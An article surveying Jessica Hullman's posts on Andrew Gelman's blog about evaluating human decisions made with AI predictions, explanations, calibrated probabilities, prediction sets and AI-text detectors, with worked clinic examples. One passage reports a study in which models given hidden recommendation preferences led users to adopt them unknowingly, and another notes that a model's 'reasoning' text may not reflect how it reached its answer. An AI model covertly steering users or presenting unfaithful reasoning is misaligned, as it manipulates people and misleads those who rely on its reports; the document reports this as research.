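# Jessica Hullman's posts on AI and human decision-making on Andrew Gelman's blog

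## Hullman, the blog and the way her posts analyse a decision

Jessica Hullman is a computer scientist at Northwestern University who studies how people reason and make choices from data, predictions and other uncertain information. She also writes for *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, a blog that the statistician Andrew Gelman started in 2004. Many of her posts there are about artificial intelligence. In them, she repeatedly asks whether people make better decisions after receiving a model's prediction, explanation or text, and what evidence would show that they do.

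Hullman holds the Ginni Rometty chair in computer science and directs the Epistemic Decisions Lab. In Northwestern University's profile, *Jessica Hullman*, she says she studies when AI outputs give people valid and useful evidence for later decisions. She has a doctorate in information from the University of Michigan, and many of the earlier papers in her curriculum vitae (2025) are about charts, including how framing influences a chart's readers, how to show uncertainty so that untrained people can use it, and how a bus app should display uncertain arrival times. Research like that often means showing people a display and asking them to judge or choose something. The AI studies that she now criticises have much the same design, but show people a model's output instead of a chart.

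Gelman is Higgins Professor of Statistics and Professor of Political Science at Columbia, according to Columbia University's page *Andrew Gelman*. He and Hullman have written together since 2020, on election forecasts, the theory behind exploratory graphics, errors shared by psychology and machine learning, prediction sets and, once, a play. She was posting on the blog by June 2021, when she mentioned in *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn't excuse...* (Hullman, 2021) that she had blogged on the subject before. Her posts open with "This is Jessica", so readers of the shared blog can tell that Gelman is not the author.

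### Gelman on chatbots

Gelman's own posts on AI are mostly about people's attitudes towards it. In an April post, *"AI" as shorthand for turning off our brains*, Gelman (2024) called the technology "absolutely amazing" and then discussed a second sense of "AI", the habit of idealising a program so much that people stop thinking for themselves. His examples include a driver who switches on self-driving mode and disengages, and an office worker who sends out a chatbot's memo unread.

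Gelman developed the idea further in September 2025. The economist Gary Smith had argued that language models are useless because a person who knows the answer has no need to ask, and a person who doesn't know it cannot trust the reply. Bob Carpenter answered in one of the blog's discussions that checking an answer is often far easier than producing one. He can never remember the exact commands for a plot, but he can tell whether a chatbot's code for it is correct. In *Generate but verify*, Gelman (2025) reconciled the two views by proposing that chatbots are good at generating and bad at verifying, so problems arise when nobody checks their output. He compared a chatbot to himself in a meeting when he has not been paying attention and someone suddenly asks for his opinion. He can still talk plausibly, even usefully, by drawing on the many things he has said before.

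Some of this is now out of date. Gelman wrote that such talk "won't ever be a creative solution to a new problem", but by autumn 2026 Hullman was discussing new results in mathematics that AI had both generated and verified. The claim about verification was already doubtful in 2025, when a commenter under the post reported that language models compared two documents in seconds and found inconsistencies that several rounds of human review had missed. Another commenter made the opposite objection, that checking fluent prose takes more work than writing it. I think this second objection will last longer, because it is about the reader.

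Hullman (2026) took up the meeting comparison in a spring post, *The "humans are imperfect reporters too" defense for ascribing little thoughts to machines*. She agreed that people run on autopilot in conversation and added that they also do it in larger matters, such as which job to take or where to live. But she argued that people can notice the difference between real and fake thinking in themselves, and that words like "reasoning" get their meaning from that experience. Similar outputs are therefore weak grounds for assuming similar processes. That spring she also wrote a post responding to Gelman's sharpest remark on AI, that typing prompts into a chatbot to produce a paper is fraud.

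"Generate, then verify" works for Carpenter's plotting code because he can look at the plot. A doctor told that a patient has a 60% risk of an illness can't check the number that way, because the patient is either ill or not, and neither fact would confirm or refute it. Hullman's training still gives her a way to assess how useful the number is.

### The parts of a decision problem

Hullman's method uses a general definition of a decision problem that Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) drew from statistical decision theory and information economics in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. Hullman (2024) explained the definition to the blog's readers that January in *Minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*. A decision problem is a choice among actions under uncertainty, scored once the truth is known. The state is the unknown fact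 that the quality of the action depends on. A signal is any information about the state that the decision-maker sees before choosing, and the definition includes how signals and states are related. The scoring rule assigns a number to every pairing of an action with a state.

In her October 2025 post *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, Hullman used the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. The actions are to take it or leave it, the state is whether it rains, and a forecast would be a signal. She gave the largest penalty to leaving the umbrella at home when it rains and the smallest to an action that matches the weather.

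The rational agent benchmark is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how often it rains and how forecasts relate to rain. This agent starts from the base rate (the prior), updates it by Bayes' rule after seeing the forecast, and picks the action with the highest expected score. No one with the same information can do better on average, so the benchmark is an upper limit against which to measure people.

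The value of information is the rational agent's expected score with a signal minus its expected score without it. Write S(a, θ) for the score of action a in state θ, and v for the signal:

value of v = E[ max over a of E( S(a, θ) | v ) ] − max over a of E( S(a, θ) )

In the first term, the agent can choose a different action for each signal, while in the second it must choose a single action for all cases. The value can't be negative because an ideal agent can ignore the signal, though real people can do worse with a signal than without one.

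### A worked example

In an invented example, a clinic has 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill. A doctor decides whether to treat each one, scoring 1 for a correct choice and 0 for an incorrect one. If the doctor knows only the 30% rate, it is best to treat nobody, which is correct for 70 patients. Then a model gives 60 patients a 10% risk, and 6 of them are ill. It gives the other 40 a 60% risk, and 24 of them are ill.

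| Model's risk | Patients | Ill | Best action | Correct with the model | Correct if nobody gets treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 | Do not treat | 54 | 54 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | Treat | 24 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 30 | | 78 | 70 |

Acting on the model is right 54 + 24 = 78 times, so the signal adds 8 correct choices per 100 patients, all in the high-risk group. The doctor would have left the low-risk patients alone anyway, so the 10% figure, though accurate, doesn't change any action or improve the score.

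The answer depends on the scoring rule, and people often disagree about which rule to use. In October 2025 Hullman advised trying several plausible rules and comparing the results. Suppose a missed illness loses 4 points and a needless treatment loses 1. Without the model, the doctor should now treat everyone and lose 70 points. With it, the doctor withholds treatment from the low-risk group (6 missed illnesses, 24 points) and treats the rest (16 needless treatments, 16 points), for a loss of 40, so the signal is worth 30 points. If a missed illness loses 10 points instead, withholding treatment from the low-risk group would lose 60 points, while treating them would lose 54. The doctor should then treat everyone with or without the model, which makes it worth nothing, even though its predictions are as accurate as in the other two cases.

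### Judging the choice by what the doctor knew

Under the simple scoring, the best policy gets 78 patients right and 22 wrong, leaving 6 ill people untreated and treating 16 healthy people. Even if one of the 6 returns a week later, seriously unwell, not treating this patient was the best decision given what the doctor knew at the time. Nothing the doctor knew set this patient apart from the other 59 with a 10% risk, and treating all 60 would have been right 6 times instead of 54.

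Judging decisions by their outcomes also makes bad policies look good. A doctor who ignores the model and treats nobody can point to 16 healthy people in the high-risk group and claim good judgement in each case. The scoring rule takes into account whether the patient is actually ill, but the score in a single case depends on both luck and the quality of the choice. The benchmark is therefore an expected score, and a fair comparison gives the ideal agent only the information the doctor had.

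In the comments under her January 2024 post, Hullman noted that evaluations often compare how accurately a doctor and a model label the same scans, although doctors in practice can gather more information before deciding. If the doctor could have ordered another test, the analysis should include that as a possible action, and failing to order it may be the real mistake.

### Where people fall short of the benchmark

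Suppose that real doctors using the model get 73 patients right instead of 78. Hullman's January 2024 post names four kinds of loss that could explain the shortfall. Prior loss occurs when a doctor starts from the wrong base rate, believing for instance that the illness is much rarer than 30%. Receiver loss comes from misreading the display. Updating loss occurs when the display shows information such as a test result, rather than a final probability, and the doctor combines it badly with the base rate. Optimisation loss occurs when the doctor understands the 60% but still picks the wrong action for the scoring rule. These losses need different remedies. A clearer display, for example, would not help a doctor with optimisation loss.

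An experiment can locate such losses only if its participants know what problem they are solving. Hullman thinks much of the research on AI-assisted decisions fails to meet this requirement. Participants may have to predict whether a defendant will reoffend without being told how common reoffending is, or the researchers may grade answers by a different rule from the one they announced. Each participant then fills the gaps in their own way, and the researchers can't tell a poor decision from a sensible answer to a different question. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) reports that only 10 of 39 studies that claimed to find biased behaviour had given participants enough information to support the claim, counting any study that did so in at least one condition. The January 2024 version of the work reported 6 of 35.

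Some experimenters defend the omissions as realistic, since people outside the laboratory also rely on intuition and seldom see a scoring rule. Hullman replies that participants bring different goals and beliefs to an experiment than to their own lives, so there is no particular reason to expect a mixture of private interpretations to resemble real behaviour. I find no data in the post that would show how large the distortion is.

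### Objections to the method

Hullman's October 2025 post defends decision theory against critics who find it unrealistic or even offensive. Some critics object that people are not rational. She answers that the theory sets a standard of consistency, and that departures from it are informative only when there is a standard to compare them with. She also responds to the complaint that nobody can agree on the truth or on a scoring rule. Anyone who calls a decision good or bad, she argues, already has some decision problem in mind, and writing it down exposes the assumptions to criticism. She says that if the truth can't be defined, researchers should not be grading the decisions at all.

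That last concession applies to much of medicine. A commenter on the January 2024 post, whose thesis was about hospital patients who suddenly deteriorate, described actions ranging from hanging a bag of fluids to calling an emergency team. If treatment prevents the predicted deterioration, it is hard to tell whether the warning was correct. In the clinic example above, this problem does not arise because treatment is assumed not to change whether a patient is ill.

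Gelman broadly agrees with Hullman but objects to careless use of decision analysis. In the comments under his *Against shallow anti-rational humanism*, he wrote that serious decision analysis exists, but that the "stupid theoretical" kind is useless because bad inputs give bad outputs. Commenters on Hullman's October 2025 post divided along similar lines. One, who had helped schedule salmon fishing in British Columbia from highly uncertain population estimates, argued that working without a model would have meant even more guessing. Another replied that a model built on few or noisy data points is hardly better than a vague guess and makes overconfidence easy.

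A commenter named Dale accepted that people can often write down a scoring rule and that an AI may then choose better than a person, but he still wanted people to make decisions that harm someone, such as where to cut off health insurance subsidies, because a person can feel the consequences and answer for them. Hullman replied that this is part of the role in some professions, that it can conflict with reducing harm across a population, and that many organisations already decide by bureaucratic rule without AI. Dale agreed about the organisations but said he did not find it reassuring.

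## Whether explanations and advice from a model help the person deciding

Researchers in explainable AI try to show people why a machine-learning model made a particular prediction. Hullman has long doubted this approach. She first argued that explanations often can't describe a complicated model accurately, and later that researchers seldom specify which decision an explanation should improve.

### What an explanation can guarantee

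In December 2023 Hullman reported on a talk by the theorist Ulrike von Luxburg at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Von Luxburg distinguished between cooperative settings, where both the supplier and the user of an explanation want it to be accurate, and adversarial ones, where the supplier has a reason to hide something. A company that refuses someone a loan gains little by revealing why, because the applicant could then change just enough to get approved.

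The company also has many explanations to choose from. SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for scoring how much each feature of a case contributed to a prediction, can produce very different explanations of the same prediction. Even a single method's explanation can change if the model is trained slightly differently. The company can pick a convenient explanation that is faithful by some definition, so a legal right to an explanation does very little to protect the applicant.

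Explanations looked more promising in cooperative settings, but only for simple models. SHAP explains a prediction using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats features as the players, and each feature's share is its average effect on the prediction as features are added in every possible order. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of illness for patients who take neither of two drugs and 60% for patients who take both. SHAP assigns 25 percentage points to each drug whether each adds 25 points on its own or the risk rises only when a patient takes both. A doctor thinking of stopping one drug needs to know which is true, because the predicted risk would fall to 35% in the first case and 10% in the second.

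Von Luxburg presented a result about n-Shapley values, which extend SHAP to joint effects of up to n features. They describe a model faithfully if n is at least the size of its largest group of interacting features. Ordinary SHAP, with n = 1, is therefore accurate for models without interactions, which people can already interpret fairly easily. Thirty features form more than a billion combinations, and a deep neural network may use far more than thirty. A complete explanation would have too many terms to read, and shortening it would average away most of what the model does.

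One commenter, who had written a thesis on acute-care clinicians and prediction software, had yet to meet a clinician who found SHAP values useful under time pressure. The commenter said most such tools fall out of use after a month or two. Hullman accepted that even meaningless explanations might lead to better decisions, but she thought this was a shaky basis for a research programme. Testing the idea would also require a sound way to measure how people rely on a model.

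### Measuring reliance on advice

Researchers often say that people rely on an AI "appropriately" when they agree with it where it is right and disagree where it is wrong. When a reader asked why Hullman considered this definition incoherent, she described a person who correctly judges that the AI is more likely to be right than they are and follows its advice, but the advice turns out to be wrong. Most researchers would call this over-reliance, although the person chose well. Gelman compared it to an even-odds bet that a fair die will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4, which is a good bet even if the die lands on 5.

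Dale doubted that outcomes could settle the matter. He argued that a model that gives an event a 20% probability isn't wrong just because the event happens, and that only many comparable cases could show that the probability was off. He wasn't sure that even presidential elections are comparable enough. Hullman replied that they seemed to agree, since she was criticising the usual definition and wanted to compare people with an ideal decision-maker instead. I think her benchmark avoids Dale's objection because it is an average over many cases.

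Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, developed the alternative that Hullman had promised in that thread. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own:

reliance level = Pr( final choice = AI's recommendation | the two recommendations differ )

The appropriate level of reliance on the AI is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and the recommendations of both the AI and the person, and must pick one of the two. The benchmark is this decision-maker's expected score. The baseline is the expected score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is higher.

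In an invented example, a doctor and a model agree about 60 of 100 patients and are right about 50 of them. They disagree about the other 40, of whom 20 have clear scans and 20 have blurred ones. The model is right about 16 of the patients with clear scans, and the doctor is right about the other 4. For the patients with blurred scans, the doctor is right about 14 and the model about 6. Always following the model gets 72 patients right, always following the doctor gets 68, and following the model for clear scans and the doctor for blurred ones gets 80.

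| Decision-maker | Follows model on clear scans | Follows model on blurred scans | Reliance level | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 50% | 80 |
| Doctor A | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 75% | 76 |
| Doctor B | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 70 |

Doctor A follows the model too often and loses 4 correct choices, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Doctor B follows it as often as the ideal decision-maker but for the wrong patients, and loses 10, which is called discrimination loss. Doctor B would do better by following the model every time, and better still by learning which scans it handles badly. The framework divides each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 8 here, so that losses can be compared across conditions.

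Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In the first, Lai and Tan had asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and found that decisions improved as the AI supplied more information. The reanalysis showed that participants in every condition would have done better by always following the AI. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' own judgements, so the experiment had almost no chance of showing that a person and an AI together could outperform either alone.

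Bansal and colleagues had avoided this problem by using an AI about as accurate as their participants. On questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations brought no detectable improvement. The researchers suspected that explanations made people trust the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from following it on the wrong questions, which suggests that explanations should help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail, instead of raising or lowering their trust in general.

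In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants did better when they gave a probability than when they had to answer yes or no, so some of their difficulty may come from turning an estimate into a choice.

The size of these losses is less certain than their source, because almost every case is unique when the material is text, and the data can't show how often the AI would be right on another case just like it. The main analysis assumed that such a case would always turn out as it did in the data, which in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the answers. That brings back some of the hindsight the new definition was meant to remove and exaggerates how well people could have done. Guo and colleagues also calculated a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions held.

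Advice from a language model raises the same problem of knowing when to follow it. In a late 2026 post, *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, Hullman argued that AI suggestions can improve a scientific reviewer's work when they fall within the reviewer's expertise, but that outside it, reviewers confidently repeat claims they cannot check. She also cited an Anthropic study in which researchers gave language models a preference for particular recommendations and had people use the models for a task. Most people adopted their model's preference, and many thought the recommendation was their own, so they had no reason to ask whether to follow the model.

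### What an explanation is worth

By summer 2025 Hullman had a more constructive proposal. Her post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* presented "Explanations are a means to an end", a paper she wrote with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun. They argue that anyone who proposes a new explanation method should name a decision problem it helps with and describe how a person would use it. Many papers instead check whether an explanation is faithful to the model or whether people find it intuitive, but neither check shows that anyone makes better decisions.

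The usual kind of explanation has no value for an ideal agent. Suppose a model uses a patient's features x to make a prediction f(x), and an explanation z is computed from both. Since f(x) comes from x, so does z. In information economics, z is a "garbling" of x, which means it may rearrange or lose information about the illness but can't add any. An agent who sees x and knows exactly how the features relate to the illness would choose the same action with or without z. Such an agent wouldn't need the model's prediction either, so the result is hardly an argument against explanations in particular.

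In practice, doctors can't extract all the information in a patient's record. An explanation might draw attention to a pair of test results that a doctor had overlooked, or let the doctor compare the model's use of the features with their own. An explanation can also help more directly by stating the probability that a prediction is correct. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often leave these probabilities out of explainable AI.

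Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three values. The clinic example illustrates them if the model's risk figures capture everything useful in the features and the doctor knows nothing beyond those features. Suppose also that an ideal agent who saw only the doctor's own predictions would get 73 patients right.

| Value of explanation | What it compares | Correct choices per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
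| Theoretic | Ideal agent with the features, against the same agent with only the base rate | 78 − 70 = 8 |
| Potential complementary | Ideal agent with the doctor's predictions and the features, against the same agent with only the doctor's predictions | 78 − 73 = 5 |
| Behavioural | Real doctors with the explanation, against real doctors with only the features and the model's prediction | 76 − 74 = 2 |

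Hullman gives the test in four steps:

1. Check that the theoretic value is high. If it is low, the task can't show whether explanations work.
2. Check that the potential complementary value is high. If it is low, the features add little to what people's judgements already contain.
3. Give people the explanation and estimate its behavioural value in a randomised experiment.
4. Compare the behavioural value with the other two, and compare people's performance with that of the ideal agent who has the features.

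In the clinic, the doctor without explanations might overrule the model for 20 of the 40 high-risk patients and leave them untreated. If 12 of these 20 are ill, the doctor gets 74 patients right instead of 78. With explanations, the doctor overrules the model for only 10 high-risk patients, of whom 6 are ill, and gets 76 right. The explanations have recovered 2 of the 4 correct choices the doctor was missing, and a better design or some training might recover the other 2. No explanation of these features can fix the remaining 22 errors. A doctor who could also see that a patient looked unwell might get more than 78 right, and the test would then need a higher upper limit.

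Researchers would sometimes stop at the first step and not run the study. In the earlier case, where a missed illness is ten times as bad as a needless treatment, the theoretic value is zero, so an experiment that found no benefit would not show whether the explanations were good. In *When are AI/ML models unlikely to help with decision-making?*, Hullman expresses a similar doubt about predictive models in general, which have enthusiasts in medicine, investment and content moderation.

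A good result in an experiment may not carry over to a working clinic, where doctors' treatment affects who recovers. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), including Hullman, argue that introducing a prediction system amounts to changing a policy. In the abstract, which appeared on the blog in September 2025, they ask researchers to study the final decisions and their outcomes as well as the predictions.

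### Reasons to explain besides a better score

Commenters on the summer 2025 post thought explanations might be worth having even if they didn't improve decisions. One pointed out that a radiologist is legally and morally responsible for a diagnosis, and that "the machine was 99.9% accurate in testing" is a poor excuse when something goes wrong. A radiologist could therefore sensibly refuse to use an accurate but opaque tool, but might use it if an explanation allowed them to review its output. Another commenter wondered who is responsible when a model gives a loan a 65% chance of default and a bank officer acts on the figure.

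A commenter also objected that subjecting people to an unexplained algorithm fails to respect them, and wanted principles like those of the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethics for research on human subjects. The commenter also described decision-makers who care about more than the score. If an AI adviser correctly predicts that a student will regret majoring in physics, and explains that the department mistreats women, some students might enrol out of indignation. A loan officer might likewise approve an applicant after learning that the AI had rejected her because being trans made her job less secure.

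Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem may be misspecified, and said the paper's last paragraph is about them. She added that researchers who do vague work on explanations don't usually explore such cases, and that they struggle to state their goals even where a clear score would be suitable.

Her answer works well for the loan officer, who learns from the explanation that the score left out something important. It can also work for the radiologist if the analysis treats using the tool as a choice with its own legal risks. It works less well for the rejected applicant, who may be owed a reason even when the reason won't change any decision.

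### Reading a language model's "reasoning"

Many language models produce a passage of apparent reasoning before they answer. In *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, a post from 14 May, Hullman (2026) argued against reading this passage as an explanation of the answer. She wrote that researchers called such text "reasoning" because that is what they wished they could see. They have barely begun to work out what causal evidence would show that the text faithfully describes how the model reached its answer.

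She took seriously the case for using mental terms anyway. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in 1983 that such terms are justified when they express something "that cannot as conveniently be said some other way". People who say that a dog wants to go out can predict what it will do without settling whether it is conscious of wanting anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of understanding a system: through its physical workings, through the purpose of its design, or through beliefs and goals that an observer ascribes to it. He called the third the intentional stance. The philosopher Keith Frankish thinks it is the only interesting way to interact with a chatbot.

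Frankish ascribes just one desire to a chatbot, which is to play a game of human-like conversation. Training instilled this desire, and it is enough to predict what the chatbot will write. On this view, a retired model's request for its own blog is a move in the game and not a sign that it wants one. People might be playing a game too, but what they do outside conversation gives independent evidence of what they believe and want. Frankish finds much less evidence of this kind for language models.

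Hullman accepts that mental terms can be useful for describing AI systems, and she sees no principled line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that people merely treat as having them. She worries that people who start by talking as if a system has beliefs will come to think that it does. McCarthy's defence of mental terms suits a programmer looking for a bug, but a suicidal person who assumes that a chatbot understands their situation may come to harm. She suggested labels such as "so-called reasoning" and "fake thinking trace" to remind people not to take the terms literally.

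She had already made fun of excessive caution about such words. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Hullman, 2026), a sketch from 22 January, a speaker mentions a language model's "beliefs" and the audience objects to every substitute. The speaker ends up with "pseudo-probability vectors" and runs out of time to present the results. Dale found the sketch belittling, because "belief" invites people to treat a program as a person. Gelman replied that chatbots don't have beliefs but that, arguably, humans don't either. Hullman explained that the speaker faced a real dilemma, since decision theorists conventionally use "belief" for any probability distribution they elicit from an agent.

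Another defence of mental terms is that people also give unreliable accounts of their own thinking, so it is unfair to expect better from a machine. Hullman rejected this on 23 May, for the reasons described earlier. Dale answered that he could deny that machines have emotions or subjective experience and still be unsure whether they reason, because nobody can explain very well how humans reason. Hullman said she wasn't asking people to give up the word "reasoning".

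By the standard of her 2025 paper, a passage of "reasoning" could be useful even if it describes poorly how the model works. A doctor could use it as a list of things to check in the patient's record, and an experiment could measure whether this leads to better choices. Trusting the answer because the passage is convincing is riskier, since the model may have reached that answer another way.

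## When a calibrated probability or an AI-text detector is enough to act on

A doctor who sees that a patient has a 60% risk of an illness may want to know whether to treat the figure as correct. One common test is whether the model is calibrated, meaning that events happen at the rate it predicts. If it is, 60 of every 100 patients given a 60% risk are ill. Some theoretical computer scientists have written that the best policy in any decision is to treat calibrated predictions as correct. Hullman examined this claim in several posts in late 2024. In 2026 she similarly asked when it is justified to reject a paper because Pangram, a program that flags text as AI-generated, has flagged it.

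### Treating a prediction as correct

In autumn 2024, Hullman argued that treating a calibrated probability as the true risk is the best policy only for someone who knows nothing else about the case. If 60% of the patients with a given prediction are ill, a doctor who has only that prediction can't do better on average than to act as if each patient had a 60% risk. She thought this was close to a tautology.

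Even then, a trustworthy prediction can be useless. In the clinic from the earlier example, a model that gave all 100 patients the base rate of 30% would be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor would still treat nobody and be right 70 times, no better than without a model. The original model, which puts 40 patients at 60% and the rest at 10%, is also calibrated, but with it the doctor would treat those 40 and be right 78 times.

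Doctors usually have information that the model lacks. Suppose a doctor notices a sign that nobody records, and it splits the 40 high-risk patients into 20 with the sign, of whom 19 are ill, and 20 without it, of whom 5 are ill. The doctor should treat only the patients with the sign, which is the correct choice for 19 + 15 = 34 of the 40. Adding the 54 correct choices in the low-risk group makes 88. A doctor who relied on the model's 60% alone would treat all 40 and make 78 correct choices in total.

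The model is as well calibrated as before. For a patient with the sign, 30%, 60% and 95% are all calibrated figures, because each is the rate of illness in some group that includes the patient. Hullman considers this a problem for doctors who must defend a particular decision against a charge of negligence, because calibration doesn't show that they could not have done better with the information available. Some algorithms can even stay calibrated, for instance by adding random noise, over a long sequence in which an opponent picks every outcome to spoil their predictions. Hullman calls this "clever posthoc error accounting", which is different from making good individual decisions.

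To make the 88 correct choices, the doctor must also know how often patients with the sign are ill. Hullman cites work by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez showing that calibrated predictions are sometimes not enough for a person with extra information to find the best policy. She adds that hospitals often keep a doctor involved because they expect the doctor to know more than the model, although she calls this a "folk belief" that needs its own evidence.

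One commenter wanted randomised trials that compare decisions made with and without a model. The commenter's example was a sepsis warning system that cut the median time to antibiotics from 3 hours to 2.3 and reduced mortality very slightly. Hullman agreed that such evaluation is necessary.

### Many groups and many decisions

Bob Carpenter pointed out in the comments that a weather forecast can be calibrated over a year but not in December. Multicalibration is meant to prevent this. It requires predictions to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap, and they are defined by a chosen class of rules, such as small decision trees. If the clinic recorded the doctor's sign and the collection included groups based on it, the 60% figure would fail this requirement, because the true rates in those groups are 95% and 25%. Multicalibration cannot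 help if nobody records the sign.

A related idea, omniprediction, is useful because developers often don't know which decision their model will serve. An omnipredictor's output can be adjusted for any scoring rule in a chosen family, and will then do almost as well under that rule as the best model in a comparison class. In the clinic, the same risk figures could serve doctors with different priorities. A doctor should treat patients whose risk is above 50% if a missed illness and a needless treatment are equally bad, but above 20% if a missed illness is four times as bad. Hullman explained later that autumn that multicalibrated predictors are omnipredictors for a broad family of convex losses, and that finding one takes about as much computation as finding the best predictor for a single loss.

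She took up the subject because several theorists had told her that communicating uncertainty was easy with a multicalibrated model, to which her reaction was "Hmmm". Multicalibration needs a lot of data, and she wondered how it could work for medical diagnosis, where there may be very many possible answers or patient features. In a group of only 25 patients with a true rate of 60%, for example, the observed rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Some medical researchers she cites consider calibration for every combination of features utopian and settle for ordinary calibration. Others nevertheless recommend testing for groups where a model does badly, which seems sensible even when the full guarantee can't be achieved.

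### A probability is not a frequency

Daniel Lakeland, a Bayesian commenter, objected to the whole framing. A forecast may give Los Angeles a 30% chance of rain on 1 November 2024, but that day happens only once and has no rate of rain. He treats probability as a measure of how credible a claim is, and frequency as something in the world that one can estimate.

He gave the example of a telescope that sorts photons from a galaxy by wavelength. A model might give a 90% probability that between 40% and 50% of future photons will land in one band. Counting photons can check that range, but there is no similar check on the 90%, because it describes how far the data and the model's assumptions support the range.

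Hullman found the example useful. She suggested that whether a Bayesian can summarise such a distribution with one number depends on the decision. Lakeland said one number is fine once there is very little uncertainty about the frequency. Hullman also asked what a Bayesian would do if nature always chose the most surprising outcome, and whether a model would then be worth building. Carpenter thought she and Lakeland were largely saying the same thing. He wrote that measuring calibration takes only a series of predictions and a record of what happened.

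Hullman returned to Lakeland's example on 31 December 2024 in *Calibration "resolves" epistemic uncertainty*. A model can estimate a patient's risk as 60%, or it can give a distribution over possible risks, which also shows how uncertain the 60% is. A doctor who must decide now under the simple scoring rule would treat the patient with either output, but a hospital deciding whether to collect more data first would want to know whether the 60% was based on ten patients or ten thousand.

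It is hard to train a model to report this second kind of uncertainty accurately. Developers can reward accurate probabilities with a proper scoring rule, under which misreporting a belief never improves the expected score. Hullman cited papers by Viktor Bengs and colleagues that prove no loss function does the same for distributions over probabilities, because there is no ground truth to compare them with. She still thought such distributions were useful for communicating beliefs and finding faults in a model. A commenter replied with a paper on cases where several people independently label the same item, which gives developers something to compare the distributions with.

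### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives the doctor a list of possible answers instead of a probability. It scores how badly the model's predictions fit held-out cases with known answers, for example by taking one minus the probability the model gave to the true answer. It then finds a cutoff that covers at least 90% of these scores, with a small correction for sample size. For a new patient, it lists every answer whose score would fall within the cutoff. If new patients resemble the held-out ones, the list contains the true answer at least 90% of the time on average.

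In the clinic, the 54 healthy low-risk patients score 0.1, the 24 ill high-risk patients 0.4, the 16 healthy high-risk patients 0.6 and the 6 ill low-risk patients 0.9. The cutoff for 90% coverage is therefore 0.6. Low-risk patients get the list "healthy", and high-risk patients get "ill or healthy".

These lists contain the truth for 94 of the 100 patients, but for only 24 of the 30 who are ill. The guarantee is an average over all patients, so it doesn't ensure 90% coverage for ill patients, and it is even less informative about a single case. The list is also least helpful for high-risk patients, for whom the model was most useful. Their list is "ill or healthy", which looks like no information, although a doctor who knew their 60% probability of illness would treat them. A target of 75% would lower the cutoff to 0.4 and change their list to "ill", which suits the simple scoring rule better.

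Hullman, Wu and colleagues, including Gelman, studied this mismatch in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025). They compared ideal uses of calibrated probabilities and prediction sets, and formalised several strategies people might follow with a set. For example, a doctor could treat the set as a shortlist, or take a large set as a warning that the case is hard. They concluded that the link between a coverage guarantee and a decision-maker's goals is unclear.

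Experiments in 2024 gave mixed results. Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. Zhang and colleagues, including Hullman, had people label images. For easy images, conformal sets were no better than simpler displays, and sometimes worse. They helped somewhat with images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small.

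### When to reject a flagged paper

A detector's flag is a simpler signal than a probability, but it raises the same question of what else matters to the decision. In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (6 June 2026), Hullman discussed a track of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that had rejected 18% of submissions without review because the detector Pangram flagged them as fully AI-generated. The organisers were following up another 13% with their authors.

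She argued that, outside settings such as teaching, people mostly care about who controlled the ideas, while Pangram detects who wrote the words. Her model has three types of author:

- Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing (40% of submissions).
- Type B authors let AI do much of the thinking and the writing (40%).
- Type C authors have their own ideas but get AI to write them up (20%).

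Only type B papers deserve rejection in this model. Let α be the probability that Pangram flags a human-written paper and β the probability that it flags an AI-written one. Then

P(B | flag) = β p_B / (α p_A + β p_B + β p_C)

Since α is about 1 in 10,000 and β is close to 1, this is roughly 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 2/3. Let c_FP be the cost of rejecting an acceptable paper and c_FN the cost of passing an unacceptable one. Rejection is the better choice only if

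P(B | flag) > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Hullman first assumed that a wrong rejection is twice as bad as a wrong pass, which puts the threshold at 2/3, exactly on the boundary. The table shows what happens to 1,000 submissions when either assumption changes, with the loss from a wrong pass set at 1. The extra type C authors in the second row replace type A authors.

| Assumptions | Type B among flagged papers | Threshold | Cost of rejecting flagged papers | Cost of passing them |
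|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% type C, cost ratio 2 | 400 of 600 (67%) | 67% | 400 | 400 |
| 25% type C, cost ratio 2 | 400 of 650 (62%) | 67% | 500 | 400 |
| 20% type C, cost ratio 3 | 400 of 600 (67%) | 75% | 600 | 400 |

Passing every paper without using a detector also gives a loss of 400, so rejecting on the flag alone doesn't improve the result in any of these cases. A more accurate detector wouldn't change this, because almost all the wrongly rejected papers are type C, which AI did write. The flag becomes useful if type C authors are rarer. At 10%, rejecting flagged papers gives a loss of 200. The flag may also be useful if the organisers can do something milder than reject a paper, such as ask the author about it.

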